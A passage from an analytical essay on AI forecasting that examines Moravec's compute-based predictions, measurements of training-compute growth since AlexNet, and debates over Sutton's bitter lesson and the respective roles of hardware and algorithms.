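But Moravec had plotted general-purpose computers, which fell well behind his forecast. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing about four instructions per cycle at five billion cycles a second, reaches 320,000 MIPS, roughly a three-hundredth of his target. Graphics processors made up the difference, and in 1998 he had doubted that specialised chips would keep their advantage for long. By 2009, as Grace notes, he had pushed his forecast back. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, so any praise for getting the 2020s right credits him with a date he had mostly abandoned.

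Moravec and his opponents also differed little over the price forecast. In a *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), written for the publisher, McCarthy recommended the book and found its extrapolations of computing power "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He disagreed with Moravec about what cheap computing would lead to.

#### The brain estimate

We have learned little from deep learning about how much computing a brain does. Moravec raised his own estimate from about 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s to 10¹⁴ in 1998. Grace cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 estimated that simulating a brain would require 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP per second, depending on how much biological detail the simulation needs. These larger figures do not refute Moravec's, because he was estimating the computing needed to do the brain's work with efficient programs, not to simulate it.

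The computing speed of a good language model cannot confirm an estimate of the brain's, because programs of very different ability can evidently run at similar speeds. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and needs about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. At 50 tokens a second, this comes to nearly 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, very close to Moravec's converted figure. But GPT-3 was well short of human level, and DeepSeek-V3, a far more capable model from 2024, uses only about a fifth as many parameters for each token.

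#### Does capability follow hardware?

Moravec's most important claim, and the one Albanie admires, was that researchers would find the right programs once they had fast enough machines to search for them. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he reasoned that evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and that engineers had already repeated much of that work. This makes it plausible that trial and error will eventually succeed, but the figure of 10¹⁸ experiments gives little basis for predicting when.

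Carl Shulman, the reader who had questioned Legg's confidence, gave a more careful version in reply to Yudkowsky. He argued that progress depends on compute, research labour and time. Compute for AI had grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so forecasters should pay most attention to compute because it was the largest source of change. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that "Labor held constant is not the same as algorithms held constant." A research community that never grows still produces new algorithms every year, and these accumulate. The growth of compute and labour alone therefore cannot show which contributed more to progress.

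Moravec's own field, robotics, fits poorly with the view that his forecasts were right. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* he expected general-purpose robots with reptile-scale computing, about 1,000 MIPS, between 2000 and 2010. *Rise of the Robots* predicted that by 2010 such machines would be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. By 2009, on his own figures, a home computer had ten times the necessary power, but nobody was selling a robot like that. The Information's *Robots Are in Their GPT-2 Era* reports that AI-powered robots still struggle with jobs such as untangling cables and chopping vegetables.

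Grace raised a similar difficulty for AI in general. In 2015 she estimated that computing cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars an hour for each FLOP per second. At that price, enough computing to match a brain, by Moravec's estimate, would cost about $3 an hour. It would have become cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour in about 2009. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". Moravec's date was later only because he based it on when the whole machine would cost $1,000. Grace expected somebody to build it a bit over a decade sooner, when it cost about $1 million, because a computer that did the work of someone earning $50 an hour and lasted three years would be worth about that much.

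She did not think this disproved the importance of hardware. By Kurzweil's estimate, hardware equivalent to a human brain still cost $1,000 an hour in 2015, and by the largest of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates it cost $1 trillion an hour. But she pointed out that if the world had already passed human-level hardware without incident, that would rule out the view that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

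Defenders of Moravec have two good replies. The first is that he never claimed AI would appear as soon as the hardware did. Gwern argued in the 2021 comments that cheap computing is a prerequisite, that research can only start properly once it exists, and that "Seeds take time to sprout". Moravec himself had told Hanson that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, his estimate for a whole brain, other bottlenecks would become prominent. This reply matches what he wrote, but it makes his claim harder to test, because delays of ten and forty years would both fit it and lead to very different forecasts.

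The better reply is that Grace estimated the cost of running a mind, as Moravec mostly had, but training one takes far more computing. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3. A single machine at Moravec's brain speed would have needed one to three centuries for the same training, depending on how one converts MIPS to FLOP. A brain's worth of computing at $3 an hour could not have produced even GPT-3 in any useful time, so nobody should have expected a revolution in 2015. The factory computers that Moravec imagined for training robots, 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, would have needed one to four months, a realistic length for a training run.

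Cannell therefore compares the compute used to train an AI system with the compute a brain uses while learning, and argues that AI systems began to match people when the two were roughly equal. This comparison is more sensible, but Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second implies that a brain performs only about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. GPT-3's training used three times as many, yet GPT-3 could not do what a 30-year-old can. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or it learns more from each operation than GPT-3 did. In the second case, hardware alone was not enough, and better algorithms would have had to make up the difference.

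#### Was the date 2010 or 2028?

The dispute over whether Moravec was vindicated is partly about what he predicted. Yudkowsky's essay is a series of imaginary conversations. In the first, set in 1988, a fictional Moravec announces that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". If that was the forecast, it failed badly. Cannell and others answered that the date in Moravec's book was 2028.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano traced the 2010 date to the sentence in which Moravec forecasts when a supercomputer will be powerful enough for a humanlike machine. The same sentence gives 2030 for a personal computer. Christiano called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable and most likely mistaken. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo checked the book for the other date. On page 68 he found the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028, but he took the passage to be about the power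 of a personal computer. By his reading, Moravec says two pages later that he expects machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years.

In its description of Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), the publisher promises human equivalence within forty years. The book opens by predicting that robots with human intelligence "will be common within fifty years", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book came out. So 2010 was the date for an expensive computer, and 2028 was roughly the date for a cheap one. The clearest date for the intelligent machines themselves is 2038.

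Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, as the early prediction looked less likely. That doesn't support the 2010 date, because the sentence about the supercomputer and the personal computer is from 1988. Moravec's views before the book are better evidence for an early date. In the mid-1970s he allowed ten years, assuming an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of that decade, as he recalled in 2004, he thought it would take about 20 years with the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. These early dates depended on funding that never came, and his admirers quote the dates he settled on after he gave up on getting it.

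Neither 2038 nor 2040 has arrived, so no one can yet tell whether the forecast was right, but it looks better than it used to. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. This is a reason to take early dates more seriously than people did in 2016, but it equally supports every other forecast of an early date, whatever its method.

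#### The kind of program

Moravec was most wrong about what a successful AI would look like. In the 1998 exchange he wrote that methods of control and learning "more situation-specialized than neural nets" seemed much superior for robots. He reasoned that the brain's designs were limited by its masses of very slow components, and that a robot with a fast processor would not have this limit. This is hard to reconcile with Cannell's view that Moravec foresaw AI built by copying the brain. Moravec used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence requires, and expected engineers to find better ways of organising the computation.

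Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview Moravec gave at 77, reports that he considers AI broadly on track and does not expect it to take much longer. But he concedes that he had pictured advanced AI as a set of modules whose functions people would program. He did not foresee that neural networks would develop their own abilities from data, or that they would so soon be able to pass for human in conversation.

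His defenders can fairly answer that he never relied much on a particular design, and that in his argument about the roof shingle he left the design to be found by experiment. He was also right, against McCarthy, that copying the conscious, logical surface of thought would not be enough.

Moravec's mistake about the order of events is harder to excuse. He expected robots to master perception and movement first, with reasoning built on top, over four generations of about a decade each, and sales of each generation were to pay for the next. Instead, language models learned to write, program and reason from text while robots still struggled to handle vegetables. Gwern asks him whether this refutes the idea that human-level intelligence needs a body. Language models gained these abilities without the robot industry that Moravec expected to fill the years between cheap hardware and 2040, so most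 of his original reason for choosing that date no longer holds.

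## How fast has training compute grown since 2012?

Moravec tracked the speed of researchers' computers, but OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* measured the compute used to train models. OpenAI attributed progress in AI to new algorithms, data and compute, and chose to measure compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to track. It thought a model's training compute was a better guide to the model's power than the speed of one chip or the capacity of a data centre.

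OpenAI chose compute because it knew how to count it, which makes it easy to give compute too much credit. A chart of compute against AI progress since 2012 shows the two rising together. A chart of dataset sizes or research staff would probably show the same, and so would one of useful training tricks if there were an agreed way to count them. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, also picked compute as the easiest to quantify of three factors (compute, data and algorithms), and described it as a proxy for progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a similar problem with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts unseen text. Pretraining loss is easy to measure, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to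 write code and solve science problems.

### Two ways of counting

OpenAI used two methods, and AlexNet's designers had published enough detail for both. The first counts operations:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The 2 converts multiply-adds to FLOP, and the 3 adds the backward pass to the forward one.

The second method starts from the hardware and the length of the run, which was about five and a half days, or 475,000 seconds:

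2 graphics cards × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 475,000 seconds × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The last factor is utilisation, the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. OpenAI usually assumed a third for GPUs, based on its own experience. The count of operations implies that AlexNet's cards ran at 32 per cent of peak, close to that assumption. For other models OpenAI hoped to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough when the largest and smallest totals differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

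These methods count the compute used in a single training run. Researchers often train a system many times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but their papers often leave out these runs. Sevilla and colleagues' dataset also covers only the final run.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI based its trend on 15 systems. The last was DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Training it took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, some 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The training compute of the largest projects had doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced roughly a sixfold rise over the same period.

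In 2019 OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, with little effect from the booms and busts in AI funding. This is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account of a field stuck at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, since doubling at that rate for 30 years gives a 30,000-fold rise. Both may be right, because Moravec described the typical researcher's machine, while OpenAI looked at headline results from programs that learn. But the pre-2012 trend is based on few systems, and OpenAI claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for its estimates of their compute.

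OpenAI also listed important recent results that had needed little compute. The table converts its estimates into multiples of AlexNet's.

| Result | Date | Training compute, AlexNet = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, a way to generate images and other data | December 2013 | Under 0.001 |
| Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers | October 2013 | Under 0.08 |
| Adam, a procedure for adjusting weights | December 2014 | Under 0.12 |
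| Generative adversarial networks, which train two networks against each other | June 2014 | About 1 or less |
| Attention, first used for translation | September 2014 | 3 |
| Transformer, the design behind most later language models | June 2017 | 15 |

None of these results is part of the trend, because OpenAI selected systems that used a lot of compute for their time. The 3.4-month doubling therefore describes how much compute the largest projects used, not how much an important advance required. AlphaGo Zero used about 20,000 times as much compute as the first Transformer, published in the same year, but the Transformer has influenced the field far more. Someone who credits compute for progress can reply that much of this influence came later, when companies trained Transformers with far more compute.

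### Did the growth stall?

Soon after OpenAI published its trend, growth in training compute seemed to stop. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov extended the data with seven later models. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, compute should have risen more than 500-fold in the 31 months between the two models.

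Part of the explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was very unusual. Most of its compute went to simulating games to produce training data, as the research institute Epoch AI pointed out in 2024. A trend line therefore looks too steep if it ends at AlphaGo Zero and too flat if it starts there.

Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 and found that compute doubled every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. When they restricted their data to the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's close successor, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. This nearly matches OpenAI's figure, so a different way of counting compute does not explain their longer six-month estimate. They suggested that either a single trend had slowed after 2017, or large companies with far bigger budgets than everyone else had started a separate trend in late 2015, which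 OpenAI had combined with the existing one.

They preferred the second explanation because it better fits what happened after 2017. But they had first sorted the models into "regular" and "large" by eye, then chosen a statistical threshold that reproduced the sorting. They admitted they were not confident in the distinction.

They also dated the start of the faster growth to 2010, two years before AlexNet, though starting the trend in 2012 instead barely changes the doubling time. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since at least 2006, and speech recognition groups turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, so the change was already under way when AlexNet, its most famous result, appeared.

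Epoch AI has since continued this work with a much larger database. Its estimates still depend heavily on which models it includes.

| Source | Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 that used a lot of compute | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
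| Epoch AI | All notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3× | 7.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× | 3.7 months |

Over ten years, the slowest of these rates would multiply compute by about 4,000 and the fastest by about 40 billion. Training compute for language models grew so quickly because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. After they caught up, around 2020, growth slowed to about fivefold a year.

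Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as four- to fivefold a year and checked this range against known models. If compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 10²⁵ FLOP; at fivefold, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, used 2 × 10²⁵. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 was among the models used to derive the range. The same method, applied only to data from before GPT-3, would have suggested anything from threefold to sevenfold a year.

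### The latest figures

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put it at fivefold a year for the largest language models since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times as much as AlexNet used, or 30 doublings in less than 13 years.

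Companies now publish much less about training than AlexNet's designers did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that GPT-6 was trained on more than 100,000 NVIDIA Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026). AlexNet used two graphics cards. But neither counting method gives a total for GPT-6 without the length of the run, or the size of the model and its training data.

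Growth has also been less smooth than an annual average suggests. GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes this to a shortage of spare chips for a much larger run and to OpenAI's finding that additional training after pretraining improved models more cheaply. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss then fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suspects that OpenAI was making up for two years in which it had not scaled up pretraining, while also applying two years of accumulated research.

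### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets?

A company can increase training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI estimated how much each contributed, using data on 63 of the largest models since 2018.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | About 40% |
| Longer training | 1.53× | About a third |
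| Faster chips | 1.41× | About a quarter |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the three factors multiply. Multiplying their yearly increases gives growth of about 3.6 times per year, below the measured 4.2, because Epoch AI did not have all three numbers for every model.

This table does not separate price from spending, because a faster chip may also cost more. Separating them requires knowing how much computation a dollar buys. Epoch AI's current figures show the performance of AI chips per dollar rising 1.49-fold a year and training costs rising 3.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold growth in compute, and on the same logarithmic scale spending accounts for about three quarters of it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found slower growth in costs, 2.4-fold a year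 since 2016. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, spending's share would be about three fifths. Both shares are rough because the periods don't match exactly, but on either estimate most of the growth came from bigger budgets.

Moravec's forecast assumed a fixed budget of $1,000, which would buy a better machine every year. If performance per dollar had improved 1.35-fold to 1.49-fold a year since AlexNet, a range that covers Epoch AI's estimates, a fixed budget would have bought roughly 50 to 170 times as much compute by the time of Grok 4. Training compute actually grew a billionfold. That growth doesn't prove that Moravec's price curve was driving AI, because it came largely from investors spending more.

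Whether compute grows because prices fall or because budgets rise matters for forecasting. Falling prices help every researcher, including those with small budgets, and do not depend on whether AI is succeeding. Companies raise training budgets when they expect a return, and they expect one largely because earlier models did well. Rising compute is therefore partly a result of progress in AI as well as a cause of it, and a chart of compute and progress cannot separate these effects. Budgets also cannot keep growing much faster than the economy indefinitely.

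Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the computing available, so some of the early growth may have been researchers catching up with existing hardware. In 2012, the year AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards, Google was already using 16,000 processor cores for one experiment. If Epoch AI is right, a shortage of affordable hardware was not the main limit on training in the years just after 2012.

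Researchers also needed new ideas, not just more money, to increase training compute. According to OpenAI's account of the period, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software to train on more. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but dividing the training examples among more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers overcame this limit with faster connections between chips and methods that could use many chips efficiently, such as processing very large batches of examples at once. In a count of training compute, all of this growth appears as compute, including the part that came from better methods.

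### How long could it last?

Two writers responded to OpenAI's analysis in 2018 by asking whether such growth could continue. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when the largest experiments would become unaffordable. Their compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. At that rate, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about what each of the largest technology companies spent a year on research and development, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. In five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1 per cent of United States national income, the share the government spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years. Brockman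 had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to last five more years on existing hardware technology, which Carey considered a bold prediction.

The tenfold growth ended well before Carey's dates, when training costs were still far below his limits. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3, thousands of times below the limit for a private company. They suggest several possible causes for slower growth among the largest models, including a chip shortage, the difficulty of dividing one model among many machines, and reluctance to keep raising budgets. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used more than 50,000 times as much as Grok 4. Carey was right, since he had presented his dates as upper bounds, but the slower growth that followed has lasted longer than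 he thought tenfold growth could.

Carey also compared the trend with estimates of the brain's computing speed. At Moravec's estimate, which Carey took as 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 1.7 × 10²² operations in 18 years. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times as many to learn Go. Carey's median estimate was much higher, at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which implied nearly 6 × 10²⁶ operations over the same period. He expected the largest experiments to pass this total within 3.5 years if the trend held, but Grok 4 came close to it after seven years.

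Two sources of the current growth, longer training runs and larger shares of the world's AI chips, are limited. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. The longest runs should reach that length around 2027, which would remove about a third of the growth unless companies add chips faster. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they took all of them, their compute would grow only three- to fivefold, and after that it could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is currently growing 2.5-fold a year.

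Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* argued that the trend more naturally suggests very capable AI will arrive later than people had thought, although many had taken it as a sign that it would arrive sooner. People had already seen how much AI had improved since 2012, so if this had taken far more compute than they realised, each increase in compute had achieved less than they realised. Such rapid growth was also harder to sustain, so progress would probably slow down soon. Garfinkel noted that people in other fields take rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that they spend exponentially more while the number of new drugs stays steady.

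This is a good argument, but Garfinkel acknowledged an exception. If AI becomes dramatically more useful once compute passes some threshold, such as what a brain uses, faster growth does bring forward the date when that happens. He doubted that anyone could make a convincing case for such a threshold. He also raised the question Hanson had put to Moravec twenty years earlier, whether progress depends on how much computing a typical talented researcher has. If it does, OpenAI's data are a poor guide to the future, because they covered only the richest projects.

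Garfinkel was right that growth in compute would slow, but AI progress did not slow with it. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, have risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when companies began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training had improved by 6 points a year. Compute has grown far less since 2017 than OpenAI's trend implied, so either each increase in compute has produced more progress than people would have expected in 2018, or more of the progress has come from something else, such as better algorithms and data.

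## Does AI's history bear out Sutton's bitter lesson?

Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, wrote *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019, ten months after OpenAI published its trend in training compute. The essay argues that the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, and by a large margin (Sutton, 2019).

Sutton's reason for the bitter lesson is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, while most researchers work as if their computers will never improve. On a fixed computer, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation "inevitably becomes available", and methods that can use it do better. Sutton thinks human knowledge and computation need not conflict in principle,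 but tend to in practice because time spent on one is taken from the other, researchers grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a program and makes it harder to scale up.

Sutton's claim that more computation "inevitably" becomes available is too strong for recent years, when most of the growth in training compute came from bigger budgets. A university group that waited for prices to fall would have gained only a small part of that growth.

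### History, advice and a claim Sutton does not make

Sutton claims that AI research has repeatedly gone through the same cycle. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first. Later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder progress. Then a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which scales up search (examining many possible courses of action) and learning.

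Sutton's advice is to work on methods that keep improving as computation grows. He opposes building in ideas about space, objects or symmetry because he thinks the world is endlessly complex and a system should discover such things for itself. A researcher could accept the history and still reject the advice, because Sutton grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, and someone with a three-year grant may care about little beyond that.

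Sutton thinks AI needs good algorithms as well as computation. In his account of speech recognition, success came when computation was plentiful and somebody had also found a good way to use it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says, "You need fancy algorithms, but you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation." Many readers have taken him to make the stronger claim that ideas hardly matter. Albanie, for example, sums up the essay as saying that search and learning, scaled up, beat hand-engineered cleverness "every time".

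Sutton predicts which kind of method will win, but not how fast AI will improve, so someone could agree with his whole essay and expect human-level AI in either 2030 or 2130. Moravec, by contrast, thought AI would improve about as fast as researchers' computers did, which gives a rate and eventually a date.

### What stayed in the winning systems

Sutton supports the historical claim with four cases. In each, some human knowledge survived in the systems that won.

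| Field | What lost, by Sutton's account | What won | Human knowledge that stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Programs built on human understanding of the game | Deep Blue's massive search | A hand-made formula for judging positions |
| Go | Attempts to avoid search by using special features of the game | Search combined with learning from self-play | Expert games, in the first AlphaGo |
| Speech recognition | Rules about words, sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | Pronunciation dictionaries, in most of the statistical systems |
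| Computer vision | Hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes | Deep neural networks | Convolution |

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. Deep Blue looked ahead by brute force, but people had written its scoring formula, or evaluation function, which used about 8,000 features of a position. Deep Blue lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Between the matches, IBM more than doubled the number of chess chips and redesigned the evaluation function, partly to fix weaknesses the first match had exposed. Because IBM made both changes before the rematch, it is unclear from the result which mattered more.

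Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. So Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997 only because chess programming was less advanced then. But programmers developed the modern program by running enormous numbers of test games between versions, on computers that nobody had in 1994. This fits Moravec's view that fast machines help people find good programs.

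The kind of search that worked for chess was hopeless in Go. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. Go programs improved sharply after 2006 with Monte Carlo tree search, which judged a move largely by playing out many random games from it. The algorithm was a new idea, and it let programs play better when given more computation.

AlphaGo Zero is probably Sutton's best evidence. The first AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, and it was stronger. But DeepMind changed the design of the network at the same time, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the human games.

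Sutton's cases are limited as evidence because he picked four fields in which general methods had already won and does not count the fields where they had not. He also sets no deadline, so if a system built on human knowledge is still ahead today, he can always reply that general methods will win in the long run.

### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. His first example was convolution, which people built into networks. Without it, a network would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, which would take vastly more computation. People also design each network's structure and training procedure. They choose and label the training images too, which Brooks considered as much a way of building in knowledge as programming it directly.

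He thought some gaps in a network's knowledge were harmful. One network built for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that error, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. The network had not learned to do this from tens of millions of training images.

Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and he did not think progress could continue on that basis. Some chip designers were reporting that the amount of computation a single chip could do, which had once doubled every year, would now take 20 years to double. Specialised chips could help, but engineers would have to design them around particular kinds of network. He concluded that researchers should compare all the resources each approach needs, including human ingenuity.

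He was right that costs would rise, but companies kept paying them, and progress did not stop as soon as he expected. Later work also weakened the convolution example. In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and learns mostly from data how they relate. It did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but better when first trained on 300 million labelled images. This is the cycle Sutton described, in which built-in knowledge helps at a small scale and limits the system at a large one, although the larger scale here meant more data as well as more compute.

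One reader who commented on Brooks's essay thought Brooks and Sutton were both right. Learned image filters had beaten hand-designed ones, but it was still useful to build in some constraints. Those constraints had to rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones, and the reader admitted that it was "not at all obvious how to do that". This is a problem for Sutton's advice. Convolution, one such constraint, helped for years and greatly reduced the computation needed to train networks, so refusing to use it in 2012 would have been a mistake. Often the only way to find out which built-in knowledge will become a hindrance is to scale up.

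### Grace: hardware against software

Two studies tried to measure how much of the progress in several fields came from computing power. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at logic puzzles, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems and machine learning. Where possible, she compared old and new programs on the same hardware. Elsewhere she subtracted a rough estimate of the contribution of faster hardware from the total improvement.

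She found that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. If the two add up, algorithms produced between a third and a half of the progress. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for about half of that. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) In one kind of physics simulation, faster computers gave a thousandfold speed-up between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms gave a further ten-millionfold speed-up.

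Grace warned that people tend to report the most impressive cases. In regular competitions, programs for solving logic puzzles improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year, but seemed to improve much faster on problems picked out afterwards. Some records were also hard to interpret. Ratings on a Swedish chess list jumped in 2008, but the list had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program took the lead.

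Machine learning is the most relevant field here, but Grace collected accuracy figures for it without estimating how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from algorithms. She reported that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, though recent progress on some vision tasks was faster. AI Impacts later pointed out that these findings only run to 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up since.

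Her results challenge Sutton less than they seem to. She compared hardware with software, while he compares general methods with built-in human knowledge. Monte Carlo tree search counts as algorithmic progress in her study, but it is also the sort of method Sutton recommends.

### Thompson: how much does compute "explain"?

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, on which every tenfold increase in computing power brings the same gain in performance.

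| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 programs | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
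| Oil exploration | BP's offshore wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

MIT News reported that between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvements "can be explained by computing power". These percentages are values of R², a statistic for how closely the points follow the fitted line. A high R² means that anyone who knew how much computing power a program used could guess its performance fairly well. The percentages do not measure how much of the progress was caused by computing power.

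Suppose a chess program gains 10 rating points every year from faster computers and 30 from better ideas. Its rating then rises in a straight line with computing power, which "explains" 100 per cent of the variation in rating even though it caused only a quarter of the improvement. Poor measurements can also make computing power seem less important than it was, because they scatter the data and lower R². The 49 per cent for Go therefore does not mean that better ideas caused the rest of the improvement.

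The weather data come close to this imaginary case. The computing power of the US weather service grew so steadily that the calendar year alone explains 98 per cent of its variation. Anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellites or the equations in the models, would appear to explain the forecasts' accuracy almost as well. In protein folding, two of the five programs are DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, which differ greatly in design as well as in computing power. The percentages also depend on the choice of scale. When Thompson and colleagues used the logarithm of the Elo rating, the percentage for chess fell from 88 to 80 and the percentage for Go rose from 49 to 63.

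Because correlation does not prove causation, Thompson and colleagues relied on experiments within each field, such as weather forecasters running a calculation for two hours instead of one to see whether the forecast improves. Thompson and colleagues also argued that organisations would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers that did not help. These are good reasons to believe that computing power improves results, but they do not show how much of the improvement it accounts for. In their conclusion, they credit half or more of the improvement to computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", so that share also includes many algorithmic ideas.

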